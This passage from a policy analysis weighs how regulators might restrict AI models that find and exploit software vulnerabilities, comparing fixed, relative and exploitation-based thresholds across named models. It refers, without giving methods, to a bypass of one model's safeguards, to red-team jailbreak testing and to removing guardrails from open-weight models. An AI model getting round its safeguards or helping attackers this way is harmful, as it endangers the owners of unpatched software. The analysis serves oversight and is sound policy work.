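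A test of one model can also miss what several models do together. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that current laws attach duties to individual models, while many risks come from systems in which models call each other and outside tools. AISLE found more than 180 vulnerabilities with such a system, built from models that anyone could use. A discovery threshold for models would not have applied to AISLE unless one of those models crossed it alone. De Mooy would extend the review to whoever assembles the system, but that could bring thousands of software companies under a rule meant for a few AI developers.

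#### The bare model or the model with safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so a rule based on the model's abilities without safeguards would treat them alike, while a rule based on what customers can do with each would treat them differently. The model's abilities without safeguards should determine how well a developer must guard its parameters against theft, since a thief would not keep the safeguards. Rules on who may use the model over the internet should depend on what users can get it to do.

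That second measurement has to allow for jailbreaks. Testing the model with ordinary requests would show only that the safeguards work on people who don't try to get past them. A regulator could instead give skilled testers a fixed amount of time, such as 500 hours, to get past the safeguards, and then measure what the model finds. In June, officials had no agreed figure of this kind, so they and Anthropic had no common way to decide whether Amazon's bypass was serious.

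The only sensible way to test an open-weight model is without its safeguards, because users can remove them. The European recital covers this in general terms by listing "the potential to remove guardrails" among the factors that affect risk.

#### Levels that go out of date

Compute thresholds go out of date as algorithms become more efficient. De Mooy adds that developers can structure training to stay below a threshold, and that later steps such as fine-tuning can change a model's abilities without crossing it. She suggests using compute as a first screen and then testing for dangerous abilities, with a power to update the criteria.

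A threshold based on the ability to find vulnerabilities goes out of date as more models reach it. Giving the threshold an expiry date would force the regulator to justify it again, perhaps every six months. A legislature could not rewrite a statute that often, so it would have to set the purpose and procedure and let an agency set the threshold.

#### Secret evidence and appeal

A regulator has to keep its planted flaws secret, but it can publish the threshold. De Mooy notes that published export rules have for decades specified the encryption key length that requires a licence, while officials have kept their assessment methods classified. A regulator could similarly announce that it will review any model that finds half of a secret set of flaws.

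De Mooy also wants every decision to come with written reasons, with only narrow redactions for national security, and wants developers to be able to appeal to a different authority. If the review runs out of time, she would let the developer release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power to stop it. This default would prevent the agency from blocking a model indefinitely by doing nothing, but an understaffed agency could let a dangerous model through by missing a deadline.

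The June controls offered little of this. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from most of the ordinary rules on challenging federal agencies in court. Anthropic negotiated instead, which HSF Kramer thinks may be the more effective strategy for other companies too. That may well be right, but a company that negotiates alone sets no public precedent for others to use.

#### Equal treatment

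Three days after the order, Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber abilities. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in July that the administration was making major policy through private letters instead of rules that applied equally to everyone.

A published threshold would fix much of this, as long as the regulator tests rival models at the same time. If it tests only the model named in a complaint, a company can use the rule against a competitor by filing one.

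#### Foreign and open-weight models

US export rules do not cover software that its owner has made widely available. Harvard Law Review mentions this exemption as a possible defence for Anthropic, but it fits open-weight models better, since anyone can download them in full. Export law may therefore be weakest against open-weight models, which are also the hardest to withdraw.

An American rule could stop an American company from publishing a model's parameters, but not Moonshot AI or Z.ai in China. The EU's AI Act applies to foreign developers who offer their models in Europe, but an attacker can download the model from somewhere else. For foreign open-weight models, a threshold is useful mainly for warning defenders that everyone will soon have a particular ability.

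### Proposed remedies

Fixed thresholds become outdated as models improve, so a rule could instead set the threshold relative to the state of the art, as the EU's AI Act does for "high impact capabilities". A cyber version might cover any model that finds at least 90% as many secret flaws as the best model tested. If the best model finds 80 flaws, the threshold is 72, and a model that finds 75 is covered. Such a rule would treat equally capable models the same regardless of who made them, and regulators would not need to predict how many flaws next year's models will find.

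A flaw in this method is that the threshold rises as models improve. If the best model a year later finds 95, the threshold rises to about 86 and the model that finds 75 is no longer restricted, although it can do as much damage as before to unpatched software. The rule also always covers at least one model, even if all the leading models are harmless. The method is therefore useful for choosing which models to examine, but it is a poor way to decide which ones are dangerous.

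Jackson and colleagues propose combining different kinds of evidence in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show how uncertain facts affect one another and each arrow has a probability attached. As new evidence comes in, the network updates the probability of the fact the regulator cares about.

A small example shows how it works. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model would substantially help attackers. Helpful models pass a discovery test 90% of the time, and other models pass it 30% of the time. Helpful models pass an exploit test 80% of the time, and others 5%. If the model passes the discovery test, its odds of being dangerous are:

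(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.9 × 0.3) = 1 to 3, or 25%

If the model also passes the exploit test, the odds rise by a factor of 16 (0.8 ÷ 0.05) and the probability becomes 84%. If it fails, the probability drops to about 7%. A rule that restricted models with a probability above 50% would cover a model that passed both tests, but not one that passed only the discovery test.

This suits the evidence well, because a high discovery score alone has been a poor guide to exploitation. The calculation above assumes that the two test results are independent once we know whether a model is dangerous. That assumption fails if both tests use old flaws that the model may remember, so a careful regulator would add memory to the network as a common cause of both results.

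The weakness of a Bayesian network is that experts would have to estimate its probabilities from very few past cases, and a developer's lawyers could dispute every estimate. Someone who started with a 1% chance instead of 10% would reach only 33% after both passes, and would not restrict the model. But officials who restrict a model without using a network make the same estimates without stating them, which leaves nothing specific to dispute. A network therefore seems better suited to explaining a decision than to triggering one automatically.

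Graded duties are the most practical of the remedies because they limit the harm from each mistake. De Mooy proposes a fixed list of outcomes for a review: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a delay of set length, or restriction under a named legal power. A regulator could combine these with separate tiers for discovery and exploitation, and add a tier between them for models that find far more vulnerabilities than public models do. Maintainers would get the models in this middle tier a few months before anyone else.

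If the regulator wrongly puts a model in the lowest tier, the developer loses some time and money, but defenders can keep using it. The June order had no such tier, and it took Fable 5 from full public release to none in an evening. However, graded duties in the United States would probably require an act of Congress because, as De Mooy points out, an executive order cannot by itself create new mandatory duties for companies.

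### Three rules applied to three models

The rules below differ in what they measure:

- Fixed discovery level: the regulator restricts a model that finds serious zero-days in widely used, well-maintained software.
- Gain over public models: it restricts a model that finds substantially more than the best public model does with the same help and budget.
- Reliable exploitation: it restricts a model that repeatedly builds working exploits for well-defended software without human help.

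The test cases are Fable 5 with its safeguards as of June 2026, Mythos Preview as of April, and Kimi K3, a strong Chinese open-weight model from July. A rule is wrong if it restricts a model when attackers can get the same help elsewhere, or if it allows a model that gives them help they can't get elsewhere.

| Model | Fixed discovery level | Gain over public models | Reliable exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
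| Fable 5 with safeguards | Not restricted. Wrong if a wider bypass follows. | Not restricted. Wrong if a wider bypass follows. |
| Mythos Preview | Restricted. Errs later, by staying in force after public models catch up. | Probably restricted at launch. Errs within weeks, by lapsing while the model still leads at exploitation. | Restricted. Errs earlier, by giving no warning before the ability exists. |
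| Kimi K3 | Probably restricted. Errs if models already available for download find as much. | Not restricted. Errs by comparing it with hosted models that have safeguards. | Not restricted. Errs if users later improve it, since nobody can recall it. |

None of the three rules would have restricted Fable 5. The flaws in Amazon's report were not zero-days, and Anthropic found that other models could match what Fable 5 did with them. If the regulator had tested the model without its safeguards, all three rules would probably have restricted it. In this case, whether the regulator tests the model with its safeguards therefore matters more than which rule it uses.

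The rules also give the same result for Mythos Preview, at least on the day Anthropic announced it. The evidence is strongest for exploitation. CERT-EU describes a test on Firefox's JavaScript engine in which Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times in several hundred attempts and Opus 4.6 did so twice. The gain in discovery was much smaller, and GPT-5.5 came within about two points of Mythos Preview on CyberGym later that month. A regulator who used the gain rule and measured only discovery might have lifted the restriction in May, when Mythos Preview was still the only model that could reliably take over a browser component.

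A fixed discovery level would probably cover Kimi K3. No public record lists zero-days that it has found, but even OpenAI's smallest model has found new bugs in FreeBSD. The other two rules would not cover Kimi K3, because hosted models were better at finding flaws and it failed its tests on browser exploits.

Under the gain rule, the result for Kimi K3 depends on the baseline. A hosted model may refuse an attacker's request, and its developer can close the attacker's account, so it is fairer to compare a model that is about to become downloadable with those attackers can already download. Kimi K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2, so a regulator using that baseline could have restricted it if the difference in their ability to find vulnerabilities was large enough.

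If an American company planned to publish a model as capable as Kimi K3, the exploitation rule would allow it. A fixed discovery level would block the release, and attackers would download Kimi K3 instead.
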